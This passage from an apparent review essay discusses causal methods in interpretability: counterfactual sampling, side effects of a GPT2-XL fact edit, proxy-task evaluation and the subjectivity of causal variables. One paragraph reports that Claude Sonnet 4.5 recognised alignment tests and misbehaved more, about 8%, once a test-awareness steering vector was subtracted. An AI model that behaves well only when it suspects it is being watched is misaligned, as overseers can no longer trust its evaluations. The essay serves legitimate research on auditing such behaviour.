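All three samplers produce the same probabilities before and after the edit, so no number of samples from the two models could show which row is right. A researcher who has the actual sampling code and the random seed can replay the draw, but the result may depend on the order of tokens in a list. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of sampler is one of several. They defend it mainly by citing Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice, which also adds noise to each option's score. Their choice is also sensible in that a new token can replace the original only if its logit has risen relative to the original's.

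They used the method to look for side effects of common interventions. In the most precise kind they tried, they edited GPT2-XL's weights so that the model would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They then generated counterfactuals for 500 continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences. An edit with no side effects should have left these texts unchanged, but they changed by 10–15% on a normalised edit distance. For 75 texts that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactuals moved it to Rome. Other details often changed too. In one text, a founding by Bernard le Gendre in 1308 became one by Pope Hadrian in 1108.

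Edit distance probably exaggerates the direct effect of an intervention. The researchers point out that changing one word alters the context for every later word. The noise is also fixed by position, so if the edited model inserts a word early on, each later word is generated with the noise originally used for the word after it.

### Judging methods by proxy tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose putting less weight on whether an explanation is the right one. Their team has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. They would instead judge research by proxy tasks, which are objective tests chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards making advanced AI safe.

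Nanda and colleagues' motivating example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests but had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues also regret spending much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders, because they learned little from those scores about what the autoencoders were good for. They learned more by testing whether classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly did not.

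Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would also pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. They regard the classifiers' poor performance as a failure of identification that theory makes predictable. That is easier to claim in hindsight, and here a proxy task had already exposed the problem. Joshi and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their framework predicts failures in advance.

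Their reply is more convincing for the 8%. For that figure to be evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, subtracting the vector must remove the suspicion without separately making bad behaviour more likely. One way to test this would be to subtract other vectors of the same length. *A Pragmatic Vision* can't avoid such questions, because its central example relies on a causal interpretation of an intervention. The review *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the approach but says it gives researchers no way to notice when a proxy has stopped tracking the real goal.

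### Choosing the variables

The essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* raises a more basic objection, that causal inference can start only after someone has decided what the variables are. It follows the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán's argument that "Does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until one says how people would gain or lose the weight, because diet, surgery and illness have different effects. The essay applies the same reasoning to the claim that an attention head makes a model truthful. Someone has to specify what counts as truthful and how the head is changed, and no theorem determines either.

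As a remedy, the essay proposes that researchers define each variable in plain language, have a language model label whether a text fits the definition, and have people check samples of the labels. Researchers would then publish the labelling procedure, which the essay calls more valuable than the code. A reader who disagreed with how "helpful" was defined could inspect a hundred examples and suggest a better definition.

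For their audit, Joshi and colleagues wrote a detailed codebook, gave it to seven language models and published the results, so readers can see that the models disagree about "encodes", and why. But the same definitions produced gap rates from 34% to 66%, so having a model apply a written definition doesn't guarantee a stable variable.

The essay also argues that a deterministic network may not count as a causal model, because structural causal models require outside noise. This argument is weaker, since the prompt can serve as the outside variable, as it does in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, and Ravfogel and colleagues put the noise in the sampling step.

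The essay is right on its main point, but the variable a researcher chooses can still be wrong for a given model. Feucht and colleagues tested whether Llama adds months modulo 12. Their interventions gave evidence against this, because the model distinguished sums of 3 and 15, which are equal modulo 12. Labelling wouldn't have settled the question, because a person can check whether an answer names the right month, but only an intervention can show which stored number produced it.
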